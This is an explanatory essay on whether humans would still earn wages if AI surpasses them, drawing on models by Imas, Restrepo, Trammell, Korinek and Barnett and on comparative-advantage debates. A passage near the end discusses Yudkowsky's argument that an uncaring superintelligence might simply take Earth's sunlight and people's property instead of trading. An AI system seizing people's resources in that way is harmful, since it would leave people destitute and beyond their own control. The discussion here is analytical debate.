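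In an economic model by Imas and colleagues, people who divide the work could outperform a machine that is more capable than any one of them. In their example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A job needs both skills, and a team's rating is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which a low score in either skill pulls down sharply. Each person rates 1.8 alone, but the pair averages 5 at both skills and so rates 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would rate 4, more than twice as high as either person but below the pair. They call this mosaic intelligence. It depends on people having different strengths and weaknesses, whereas copies of one AI model all have the same weaknesses.

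A test that compares an AI with one person at a time will therefore overstate how close it is to replacing a department. But mosaic intelligence ends once the AI scores above 9 at both tasks, because adding either person to its team then lowers the team's average score. After that, a person could contribute only by coordinating the others or by costing less than the AI.

### Learning from a stronger machine

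People could also learn from a better machine. Home chess computers spread long before engines beat the world champion, but they reached people at different times. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used these differences in timing to estimate the computers' effect on players. Players improved because the computers could stand in for human training partners, who were scarce. But the computers didn't make the odd mistakes that people make, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

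The best chess players have also taken ideas from engines. Fortune (2016) notes that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, was known for playing the kind of "ugly" moves that engines favour, although he played down the role of computers in his early training. Top players now make far fewer mistakes than they used to. According to The Spectator, 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five championship matches. Engines can explain only part of this change, because strong engines did not exist for most of those 130 years.

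Learning from machines makes people better, but it doesn't close the gap, because the machines keep improving too. When Edwards checked his old correspondence games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he had cherished. Such learning is still very valuable to someone who competes against other people, but less so to someone whose customers could use the machine directly.

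It is also unclear whether working with AI every day teaches people anything. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* measure how well people do a task with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these experiments do not establish how people's skills change over time.

### Who still earns money

Professional chess players still make a living, although a free program can beat them all. The world championship, which forbids engines during play, has a prize fund of more than a million dollars. People who compete with an engine's help earn much less. The 2014 Freestyle Battle had a prize fund of $20,000. Anson Williams, who won it under the name Intagrand, played 29 games over more than nine weeks, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014), and the first prize was $5,500. In 2025, a retired physicist donated $2,000 in prize money for a correspondence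 tournament that tried out the new scoring system he had devised.

Centaurs, teams of humans and chess engines, played better chess than grandmasters but earned far less. Their audience was small because people who watch chess mostly want to see two people struggle. The Spectator's columnist called the level of play in correspondence chess "frankly, far too much for my taste". Even the leading engine championship starts its games from unbalanced positions, because otherwise too many would end in draws.

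Most workers are paid for the result of their work. A company that needs a contract in German wants an accurate translation and seldom cares how hard the translator worked on it. Suppose a translator produces 500 words an hour at 10 cents a word, and so earns $50 an hour. If she corrects machine drafts instead, she produces 1,500 words an hour and earns $150 at the same rate. But if every other translator has the same software and competition cuts the rate to 3 cents, she earns $45 an hour, although she is three times as productive. If the drafts are good enough to use without correction, the company no longer needs to hire her.

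So the finding that AI improves people's work does not show that it raises their pay. The experiments in the two reviews measure quality or speed, but a translator's income also depends on the rate per word, how many more words customers buy when translation gets cheaper, and whether they still want a person to check it. Cheaper translation could bring in enough new customers to keep every translator busy, but if the rate had fallen by 70%, each translator would have to translate more than three times as many words to earn the same amount.

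Imas and colleagues see no big effects of AI on employment so far in the labour market as a whole. They describe leaner start-ups, flatter hierarchies, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work across teams. They attribute this to AI being good at many tasks but still poor at coordination. In their model, pay depends on what a person adds to a group. A coordinator who is weak at both coding and writing would rank last on a test of individual skill and earn 0.70 working alone, but she earns 2.41 in a firm because she makes six specialists more productive.

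This is reassuring about the present but weak evidence about superintelligence, because in most occupations AI does not yet outperform workers. The remark also comes from the introduction to a theoretical paper, and Imas and colleagues do not test it. In their example, superhuman AI leaves the coordinators unemployed.

### When customers want a person

Some customers will pay for human work even if a machine could do it better. They may do so for two reasons, which have different consequences. They might think people are better at the job, perhaps because a therapist understands grief in a way that software does not. Or they might care who did the work, whatever its quality, as when a parent prefers her daughter's clumsy birthday card to a beautiful printed one.

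Some customers may choose a machine that does the job better than a person. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from an AI that used vast amounts of compute to diagnose and treat illness, just because it lacked a human touch. In his model, an AI that lacks a human touch simply needs more compute to make up for it.

This would not persuade the second customer, because more compute cannot make a machine her daughter. Many services involve both motives. A patient may want the machine's diagnosis but want a person with him when he hears it. Part of a nurse's or doctor's job might survive this way, though it would be a different job and might need less training.

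Sport belongs almost entirely to the second case, because audiences pay to watch people compete within human limits, and the rules protect those limits. Sprinters keep their audience even though motorcycles are faster. Chess professionals are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to accountants. Audiences also concentrate on the best few players, so a sport can support well-paid stars and still employ very few people.

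Even a strong preference for human work reliably helps the people who do it only if others can tell whether a person did the work. Tournament organisers can watch the players in a hall and search them for phones. In correspondence chess, players sit at home for months, and the sport allows engines. When Nickel wrote about the many draws, one reader asked why organisers didn't ban computers, but conceded that organisers could detect their use only by statistical analysis of the moves. Similarly, if a reader who wants novels by human authors can't tell them from machine-written ones, authors who use AI can charge her the same price, and the extra money she is willing to pay will not reliably reach the people who write without it.

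Live performance and hospitality avoid this problem, because the customer can see who is serving or singing. Restrepo expects that people may keep doing this work, partly because customers prefer it and partly because an economy can keep growing without more waiters or singers. Replacing them would take a lot of compute, which may be more profitable to use elsewhere. People in these jobs would keep their work but might not share in the growth, since in his model their wages stay below the cost of automating it.

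## If AI is better at everything, why would anyone still hire a person?

An employer with no preference for human workers may still have a reason to hire a person, because compute is limited and an hour that an AI spends on one job can't be spent on another. An AI that produces more per hour than people at every job has an absolute advantage in all of them. People can still have a comparative advantage in some jobs, because they give up less other work to do them than the AI would. The economist David Ricardo used comparative advantage in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trading with another that makes everything with less labour.

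### The arithmetic

Suppose that people want only two things, written reports and care visits to elderly people, and that AI is better at producing both.

| One hour of | Reports | or care visits | Reports given up per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| A person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Improved AI | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |

The AI is 100 times as productive as the person at reports but only 10 times as productive at visits. If the AI splits an hour equally between the two and the person spends that hour writing one report, together they complete 51 reports and 25 visits. If she makes 5 visits instead, the AI needs to make only 20, which takes it 24 minutes. In the other 36 minutes it can write 60 reports. Together they now complete 9 more reports and the same number of visits, although neither works any faster.

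The price of a visit determines who gets the nine extra reports. A customer can get a visit from the AI by giving up 2 reports, so nobody will pay the person more than that. As long as some AI time still goes into visits, competition will also keep the price from falling below 2 reports. At that price she earns the worth of 10 reports an hour and gets the whole gain. But if there were enough people to make every visit anyone wanted, they would undercut each other, and the price could drop as low as 0.2 reports. She would then earn the worth of 1 report an hour, and the gain would go to the AI's owner and the customers.

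Now suppose that an improved AI can make 500 visits an hour and still writes 100 reports. A visit is then worth only 0.2 reports, so the person's 5 visits an hour earn her the equivalent of 1 report. She could write that report herself in the same time, so she no longer gains from trade. Her pay, counted in reports, has fallen by nine tenths, though she works as well as before. The AI is now 100 times as productive as she is at both jobs, and people gain from comparative advantage only if the AI's lead is larger at one job than at another. If the AI improved further, to 5,000 visits an hour, she would gain from trade again, because a report would be worth 50 visits and she could earn more by writing reports than by making visits.

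### Noah Smith's argument

A widely debated application to AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post by Noah Smith on his economics blog Noahpinion, which he republished in 2026 with clarifications. Smith assumes that AI may become better than people at every task. He thinks it is possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people would still have well-paid jobs, many of them similar to those of 2024.

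In his example, some amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. The same compute could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn elsewhere, which Smith assumes is much less than $200. So it makes sense to leave the appointment to the person, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

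The example works only if there is still $2,000 engineering work for the AI to do. Smith's critics answer that compute will become cheap enough to supply both engineering and medicine. Smith replies that no amount of compute would guarantee this, because a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. But the cost of using AI as a doctor depends on the most valuable job still waiting for compute, which may be worth much less than the best job AI already does. Whether that cost rises or falls depends on whether people think of new uses faster than companies build data centres.

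Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* (2026) argues that compute will stay scarce, partly because chips are approaching physical limits. It estimates that shrinking transistors can bring only about a 140-fold further improvement, less than the 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. This is weak evidence of a limit on how far the price can fall. Transistors shrank only modestly in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, and it could continue.

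Smith's argument requires a limit that applies to AI and not to people. Compute is such a limit because human brains do not run on it, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. If companies could easily turn more energy into more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith compares this with agricultural companies on the Colorado River, whose water use has sometimes left nearby households short. He doubts this will happen with AI because turning energy into chips is difficult and expensive, and he cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

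In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman published emails the two exchanged on this question in March 2024. Newman asked why someone who wanted only to increase wealth would spend anything on feeding and housing workers, when the same resources could build more chip factories and so more AI. He argued that compute is limited this year, but that over decades people can invest in raising the limit. Smith answered that whether they can do so depends on technology. They agreed that people would have plenty of work if nature limited the supply of AI, or if governments did so by restricting energy for data centres. Without either limit, people could live on a share of the wealth, for instance from nationalised natural resources. Newman does not expect a natural limit to hold.

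In 2026, Smith described his post as advocating some kind of limit on data centres. Good jobs would then depend on legislation, which is much less reassuring than a theorem. A limit would leave energy and land for people to use, so they could heat their homes. But it would not necessarily protect their hourly wages, because chips and software that use less power would still let the permitted data centres do more work every year.

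### A job that does not pay for food

Comparative advantage determines which work people should do, but it does not guarantee that the work pays a living wage. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that there is always a job for somebody who will accept an arbitrarily low wage. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out that the same happens without AI, since about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet even though they can specialise and trade.

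The care visits show how this could happen. Suppose AI costs $200 an hour to hire and makes 50 visits in that time. A visit then costs $4, and a person who makes five an hour earns $20. If the price of AI falls to $20 an hour, a visit costs 40 cents and she earns $2 an hour. She still has her comparative advantage, and if she bought only reports and visits she would be no poorer, because their prices have also fallen tenfold. But she also needs food and a room, and if scarce land keeps those as expensive as before, she cannot live on her wage.

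One commenter on *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 essay on the same dispute, wrote that wages may fall, but so may the prices of what people want to buy, and what matters is which falls faster. Smith is more hopeful. He writes that if income per head reached $10 million, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut. But even they would have no reason to pay that much if a machine gave an equally good haircut for $3. A human barber could therefore charge $300 only if machine time stayed expensive or customers wanted a human barber.

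Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* reviews the formal economics and finds no agreement about wages. In his own models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of jobs and their wages fall to zero. In a 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, workers do better, but only if the economy keeps creating tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. Susskind agrees with Smith that leaving people idle would be wasteful, but he does not think any economic law makes the work they would do well paid.

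### The horse

Horses are the usual example of workers that comparative advantage did not save. According to *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, there are 40% fewer of them in the world than in 1890, and 90% fewer in Europe, although a horse can still pull a cart. Suppose a horse hauled $10 worth of goods a day and cost $6 to keep. If lorries cut the price of haulage by 80%, the horse's work is worth $2 and its owner loses $4 a day. Smith notes that feed had become cheaper, and that the bigger problem was that horses took up city land and people's time that had more profitable uses.

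*What about the horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people would fare better than horses did. Engines were roughly 100 times as good as horses at all the work horses did, just as the improved AI is 100 times as good at both reports and visits. A real AI's lead over people is likely to vary far more from task to task. Labour economists find that even people with and without a college degree are imperfect substitutes for each other, and they are surely more alike than a person and a computer. People can also use new technology, whereas no horse could learn to drive a tractor. And people own the AI, so they can spend the money it earns on other people's goods and services.

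The post concedes that people who can produce more won't necessarily earn more, because the price of what they produce may fall faster than their output grows. It also says its argument could fail if robots with roughly human intelligence took many jobs without making society much richer.

The post's claim about engines is doubtful. Commenters pointed out that a horse steers itself, finds its own food and produces more horses, none of which a lorry can do. If horses lost most of their work despite these advantages, an uneven lead protects workers less than the post supposes. One commenter argued that ease of copying mattered more. Raising a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another copy of an AI takes about 20 minutes. Wherever engines were even slightly better value, factories could build more of them, and the same might be true of AI. This argument fails if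 compute is scarce, since every copy needs compute to run.

The fate of horses also depended on their owners, who sold them for slaughter or did not replace them when they no longer paid for their keep. Nobody makes that decision about people. A person whose wage does not cover her food may have savings, a family or a pension, and she can vote. These could keep her alive without giving anyone a reason to hire her.

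### The cost of dealing with people

Employers pay for materials and equipment as well as a worker's hours. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?), Newman objects that people would often make worse use of them than AI would. He would not choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, or have a person drive a van if AI drove much more safely.

When people and AI compete for the same equipment, a worker can be too expensive at any wage. Suppose a machine tool makes $300 of parts an hour when an AI runs it and $240 when a person does. If the AI's compute costs $50 an hour, the owner keeps $250 with the AI, but only $240 with a person who works for free. A reader of Newman's post replied that AI would be expensive because its owners could earn so much from using it in scientific research. If the compute cost $150 an hour, the owner would keep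 $150 with the AI and could pay a person up to $90 to run the machine. Newman and the reader are each right under their own assumptions about the price of compute. Either way, people would do better in jobs that need little equipment, such as care visits.

Newman's second objection concerns what economists call transaction costs. Finding the right person, agreeing on a price and explaining the job may take longer than having an AI do it. In the care example, a person's five visits save the AI six minutes. If it has to spend six minutes an hour arranging and checking her visits, it gains nothing by hiring her. If the AI became ten times as fast at both reports and visits, her five visits would save it only 36 seconds. That saving would still be worth 10 reports, but hiring her would help only if arranging and checking her visits took less than 36 seconds.

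A person's slowness is a smaller problem for an AI than the work of explaining things to her, because the AI can do something else while it waits. Delay is a serious problem mainly when other work depends on hers, as when roofers on a building site cannot start until the inspector has visited.

AI agents are already much faster than people at some computer work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.6% less time on tasks where both succeeded, so a job that takes a person an hour would take an agent about seven minutes. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents running on two different models cost $0.94 and $2.39. These figures include tasks the agents failed, so they overstate the saving. According to the study, people may also still have to check the agents' work. If a person earning $40 an hour spent fifteen minutes checking a task, that would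 cost $10, about four times as much as the more expensive agent.

Because checking takes time, firms have a reason to keep people out of the middle of a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps in which the AI can do several in a row and a person checks only the last. Suppose a job has three steps, each check takes six minutes, and the AI gets each step right 90% of the time. A failed attempt has to be redone and checked again, so checking every step takes an average of 20 minutes. If the AI does all three steps in a row, it succeeds only 73% of the time, but checking takes just over 8 minutes on average. If a person does the middle step, the AI's other two steps need separate checks, which take more than 13 minutes on average. The firm would therefore leave the middle step to the AI even if a person could do it perfectly in no time.

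Checking only the end result is faster when the AI is reliable, but checking each step is faster when it is unreliable. At a success rate of 50% per step, checking each step takes 36 minutes and checking only the end takes 48. As AI gets more reliable, people can lose work that they still do better than the AI does.

People can also make it harder for the rest of a team to work together. Imas and colleagues give each worker a coordination score. If workers score above 1, output per worker keeps rising however large the firm grows. Most of the people in their example score 0.75. Suppose an AI scores 0.95, and a person who scores 0.75 does every task as well as the AI. By their formula, the best firm made up only of AI copies has 34 members. If people are a tenth of the members, the best size drops to 24, and output per member falls by about 6.5%. After paying for its AI copies, the firm would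 have enough left to pay each person about a third of what a copy costs.

These scores are hypothetical, but AI might plausibly coordinate better than people because copies of a model can pass on everything they know about a job, whereas people hand over a summary. At present, people often coordinate better. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks, partly because information got lost between agents.

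Newman's third objection is that the work people are best at might change faster than they can retrain. Smith shares this worry. He imagines that AI takes over medicine and then, ten years later, becomes too valuable elsewhere. Patients would need human doctors again, but by then the medical schools would have withered.

None of these costs matters if the purpose is to have a person do the job. Susskind discusses work that people think a human being ought to do, such as sentencing a criminal or deciding whether to fire a weapon. He argues that this belief protects jobs reliably only when it does not depend on results. People who want human judges because they make better decisions will change their minds when a machine makes better ones, unless they also think that only a person may send another to prison. But a society needs few judges, so such work could not employ many people.

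### Trading with people or taking from them

People who claim that a superintelligence would not trade with humans often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts thinks we don't because we cannot tell ants what we want or what we would pay, and that most people are wrong about this. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or looking for leaks in walls. She estimates that a million ants would eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. For that they could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, which a human cleaner would do for around $35 an hour.

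AI can talk to people, so this obstacle would not stop it from trading with us. *Comparative advantage and AI* likewise treats coordination, not a difference in power, as the usual barrier to trade, though a commenter replied that people may soon be able to kill every mosquito and might do so even if mosquitoes could trade. Grace also gives a reason for pessimism, which is that ants can do many things people cannot, while people might eventually be unable to do anything AI cannot. That would make us less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

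The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, disputes the idea that superintelligences would leave us alone because the solar system has plenty for everyone. He imagines them surrounding the Sun with collectors to capture all its energy. They would lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Nor would he pay $77 for a biscuit he wanted, because he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people could buy their sunlight only if they used it to make something that a superintelligence valued more than what it could make with the same light.

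Yudkowsky limits his claim to AI that does not care about people. He says a superintelligence that wanted to keep everyone's body running could do so with 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The argument therefore depends on what AI would want, which cannot be inferred from comparative advantage.

The comparison with Arnault also concerns refusing a gift, but people already have their sunlight, and Arnault is not allowed to take $77 from a stranger. Whether AI would gain by trading with people is therefore a separate question from whether people could keep what they own if it did not want to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this distinction. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal each own their land and labour, and either can refuse to trade and support itself. Trade makes both better off than they would be on their own. If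 England conquered Portugal, it might still be efficient for the Portuguese to make wine, but England would decide whether they got anything for it. Horses were always in that position, since they could never refuse to work for their owners.

Yudkowsky mentions the Europeans who took land from Native Americans. Trade would have made the Europeans richer, but taking the land could make them richer still. If a superintelligence could easily take what people have, the gains from trade would give it no reason to pay them.

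People could also lose out even if everyone respects their property rights. If AI companies outbid farmers for land, landowners who choose to sell are better off. Those who keep their land can refuse a bad wage and grow their own food, just as Portugal could refuse to trade in Ricardo's example. A tenant who owns only her labour has neither option, and she will be destitute if her rent and food cost more than anyone will pay for her work.

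## What would set the level of wages?

AI would cap the pay of anyone whose job it could do, just as the $12 machine limited what the bakery would pay a baker. The cap is the compute cost of replacement, which is the price of the compute needed to do an hour of the person's work. If that hour takes c units of compute and each unit costs p, the person's hourly wage w cannot stay above c × p for long.

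Suppose an AI needs 2 units of compute to do what an accountant does in an hour, and a unit costs $3. Her hourly wage cannot stay above $6. If better software then cuts the compute needed from 2 units to a quarter of a unit, the cap falls to 75 cents. It stays at $6 only if the price of compute rises eightfold, to $24 a unit. That could happen if AI also became eight times as efficient at all other work, because each unit of compute would then produce eight times as much and its owners could charge eight times the price.

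The wage can be lower than the cap if many people compete for the same job, or higher if customers insist that a person do the work. In Restrepo's model, no customers insist on this, and most wages settle exactly at the cap.

### Essential and supplementary work

Restrepo models the economy as many kinds of work, each of which can be done by people, compute or both. He assumes that someone develops AGI and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

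Work is essential, or "bottleneck" work in his terms, if output cannot grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work also grows or its price rises without limit. His examples include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, and says academic economists may belong here too. Both lists are illustrative because the boundary depends on what people in the future will want.

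In his model, compute ends up doing some of every kind of essential work. If only people cooked, for instance, the amount of cooking would stay fixed while compute multiplied the output of everything else. Cooked food would become so expensive that it would be profitable to use compute for cooking as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage, because when one trading partner is much larger than the other, only the smaller one has to specialise. In the example of reports and care visits, the AI did both and so set the price of a visit.

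The wage is easy to calculate in a very small economy. Suppose it produces only delivered meals, and each meal takes one hour of cooking and one hour of delivery. People can work 10 hours in total. Replacing an hour of their cooking takes 4 units of compute, and replacing an hour of their delivery takes 1.

Before AI, people cook for 5 hours and deliver for 5, so they make 5 meals and earn half a meal an hour. With AI, machines need 5 units of compute to make a meal on their own, so each unit is worth 0.2 meals. A person who cooks for an hour frees 4 units, enough to make 0.8 more meals. Delivering for an hour would free only 1 unit, so she cooks, and employers bid her hourly wage up to 0.8 meals. This wage is c × p, where c is the 4 units of compute she frees and p is the 0.2 meals each unit is worth.

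| Units of compute | Meals made | Wage per hour, in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 28 | 0.8 | 28.6% |
| 1,000 | 208 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 2,008 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

Wages rise by 60% because people can leave the deliveries to machines. After that, wages stay at 0.8 meals however much compute the economy adds, because an hour of cooking still saves only 4 units of compute. The owners of compute get every additional meal.

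Restrepo compares brains with computers to suggest how small labour's share could become. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, or around 10^26 to 10^28 for the whole population. He writes that total compute could one day reach 10^54, a speculative figure about physical limits. His figure for the computers of recent years is 10^21, about as much as 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, labour's share would become tiny only after an enormous expansion of computing, but this would happen much sooner if AI needed far less.

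Supplementary work that people still do, such as waiting tables, pays less than the cap. Restrepo explains that this work isn't automated because there are already enough people to do it cheaply.

### Who would be better off

The meals example fits Restrepo's result that workers as a group do not lose from AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In his proof, if total wages fell below their level before AI, a group of workers with the usual mix of skills could leave the AI economy, produce things the old way and earn the old wages. Their move would raise total output. But a competitive market already puts people where they add the most, so moving them cannot raise output. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before AI.

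The proof covers only the total, so some people could still lose a great deal. An anaesthetist may earn $200 an hour because nothing else can do her work. If AI learns to do it with $40 worth of compute an hour, her pay falls to $40, while a cook's may rise.

How suddenly wages change depends on whether compute or know-how runs short first. If compute is scarce, firms automate the tasks that need the least compute, and people gradually move to the rest. Total wages rise steadily, although pay in a particular occupation can fall for a while. If know-how is scarce and compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose tasks AI still can't do may earn large premiums, but their wages drop at once when AI can do the last of those tasks, because they have nothing left to move to.

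Other scarce resources weaken the proof. Workers who withdrew from the AI economy would need land for their kitchens and have to pay rents that AI companies had bid up. Restrepo thinks the possible harm is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and land income combined would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labour. But tenants who own no land could lose even if the total rose.

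### When full automation raises wages

In Restrepo's model, the wage is constant because compute can fully replace people in the work that sets the wage, and because doubling both compute and people doubles output. Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, varies these two assumptions in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. He defines full automation as AI and robots being able to produce everything people consume, using inputs that cost less than people now earn for the same work. Almost any economic model, he writes, predicts that output would then rise greatly and labour's share of it would fall greatly. The wage depends on both, so it could rise or fall.

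He writes output Y as a function of capital K, which includes computers and robots, and hours of human work L. Capital has productivity a and labour has productivity b, so doubling b has the same effect as doubling the number of workers. The wage is the marginal product of labour.

If capital and people are perfect substitutes, machines can replace people in every task and are no more productive with people working alongside them. If they are close but imperfect substitutes, machines can produce everything alone, but people still add to output, and their contribution becomes more valuable as the number of machines grows. Returns to scale describe how output changes when capital and labour both double. Output may double (constant returns), less than double, perhaps because land runs short (decreasing returns), or more than double, because a bigger economy can specialise further (increasing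 returns).

| When capital and labour both double, output | Perfect substitutes | Close but imperfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Wages fall | Wages could rise or fall |
| doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages rise |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

His example of imperfect substitutes with constant returns is Y = (√(aK) + √(bL))². If b and L are both 1 and aK grows from 1 to 10,000, output grows from 4 to 10,201. The wage rises about fiftyfold, from 2 to 101, while labour's share of output falls from half to about 1%.

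If machines and workers are perfect substitutes and returns to scale are constant, Y = aK + bL, and the wage is b however many machines there are. This is Restrepo's case, where b equals c × p. With decreasing returns, as in Y = √(aK + bL), the wage falls as machines multiply. If b and L are 1, it falls from 0.25 when aK is 3 to 0.05 when aK is 99.

Trammell argues that, with constant returns to scale, workers could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. The kilowatt-hour would have become as valuable as an hour of their work. The owners of power stations would get rich, but the workers would lose nothing. He thinks people expect wages to fall because they picture a single occupation. Robots that enter only one trade, such as hairdressing, drive down its pay because customers want only so many haircuts. Pay falls across the whole economy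 only if something else, such as land, runs short.

The perfect-substitutes case does not settle how high b is. Trammell assumes that the owners of capital divide it between robots and the equipment that robots and people use. Adding robots then works like adding people. If capital's weight in production is 0.4, meaning that 1% more equipment raises output by 0.4%, owners do best when each worker, human or robot, has equipment worth two thirds of the price of a robot. If a robot costs $150,000, each worker has $100,000 of equipment, and human wages do not change if people had that much before. If a robot costs only $15,000, each worker has $10,000 of equipment, and human wages fall by 60% from the same starting point. Under these assumptions, human wages are lower the cheaper robots are.

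Past data cannot show which column of the table applies. Albrecht reports in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital are well below the level at which machines could produce everything alone. But those estimates come from economies where factories still needed staff. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI changes this.

### Korinek and Suh's calculation

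In 2024, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh tried to work out where wages would settle if capital became a perfect substitute for labour and labour's own productivity stopped growing. By Trammell's account, they start with a standard production function, Y = T × (sK^r + (1 − s)L^r)^(1/r), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and T is the level of technology. The weight of capital is s, and r measures how easily capital replaces labour, reaching 1 when the two are perfect substitutes. Korinek and Suh choose r and s so that the function roughly fits today's economy, then raise r to 1 and leave s unchanged. The function becomes Y = T × (sK + (1 − s)L), so the wage is T × (1 − s). They conclude that wages would stagnate at a low level.

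Trammell objects that nothing justifies keeping s fixed while r changes. One could just as well fix the difference between s and r, which would give a different wage. He writes that Korinek agreed, when they discussed it, that there was no particular reason to keep s fixed.

The choice of unit for capital can greatly change the predicted wage. Suppose an hour of work today yields $100 of output, of which $60 is the wage, and r is −1. If we count capital in units that give one unit per hour of work, s must be 0.4 to match these facts, and the wage after full automation is $60. If we use units a quarter of that size, s must be about 0.73, and the predicted wage is about $12. Both versions describe the same economy, so no measurement of it could show which is right.

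Trammell's criticism is about how low wages would settle, and it leaves open whether they would fall at all. *The economics of transformative AI*, the transcript of a lecture by Korinek, describes a similar path, in which wages probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then collapse. Restrepo also finds that wages drop suddenly when AI masters the last task in an occupation. How far wages fall depends on b, the output that an hour of human work would still add, and theory alone does not determine b.

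### Land and the limits of technology

Matthew Barnett's 2025 article for Epoch AI gives the best-known case for decreasing returns. He treats AI that can do every job as a huge addition to the workforce. If M is the total amount of work by people and AI, and N is land, output is

Y = T × M^λ × K^κ × N^ν,

where the weights λ, κ and ν add up to 1. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. An hour of work earns λ × Y / M. Land is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase, and Barnett uses it to stand for anything essential that people cannot make more of.

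With weights of 0.6 for work, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, ten times as much work with no new capital cuts the wage by 60%. Barnett thinks something like this could happen early on, because computer chips multiply much faster than factories or railways. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage falls by only 21%. If work and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage halves, and if they grow a millionfold, it falls by three quarters. Doubling T would cancel the effect of the thousandfold growth. With these weights, scarce land lowers wages slowly, and ordinary technical progress could more than offset this.

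Barnett accepts this for the near future. AI could speed up research, and wages might rise for many years after AI arrives. But he argues that progress must eventually stop, because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows enough, each additional AI worker lowers the wage.

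Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor because when people who could not afford food died, labor became scarcer and wages rose again. AI workers would remove this floor, since they can keep working as long as their output pays for their energy. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers are his judgment, not results of the formula. He has already allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who want a person, and his hope that technology will keep helping people.

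The odds look less strange if one measures wages in land rather than in goods generally. In the formula, the rent on land is ν × Y / N. When work and capital grow a thousandfold, rent rises about five hundredfold while the wage halves, so an hour of work buys a thousandth as much land. Better technology does not increase the amount of land an hour of work buys, because a higher T raises wages and rents in the same proportion. It can keep people fed only by letting them grow more on each acre.

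Critics of Barnett have asked why he counts AI as labour. Economists count the power loom as capital even though it replaced weavers, and capital has raised wages for two centuries. Trammell's analysis suggests that the label makes no difference. Machines raised wages as long as they needed people to run them, but Barnett assumes machines that don't. That assumption is about technology, and a production function cannot show whether it is right.

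Critics also find it absurd to worry about wages once technology reaches its physical limits, since a civilisation that advanced would be immensely rich. Barnett largely agrees and is broadly optimistic about human welfare, because people could live on investments, public support or charity. But he adds that they might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

Trammell differs from Barnett mainly on how much fixed factors matter now. He notes that owners of natural resources receive only a small share of today's income, and concludes that constant returns are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy is not too far from its present state. An economy with a thousand times as many workers would be very far from that state. If land became the only scarce input, its share of income could grow well beyond 10%, and wages would then fall faster than in the example.

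### Priced out of tools

Workers need tools as well as land, and owners would rather rent tools to an AI that gets more out of them. Suppose an AI company can earn $900 a day from a tractor and a field, while a human farmer can earn $400. Competition between AI companies pushes the rent towards $900, and a farmer who paid that would lose $500 a day. She can still dig with a spade, but then she earns only what she can produce with it. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* similarly concludes that people would keep only jobs that need much labour and little capital, which it calls a very slim set.

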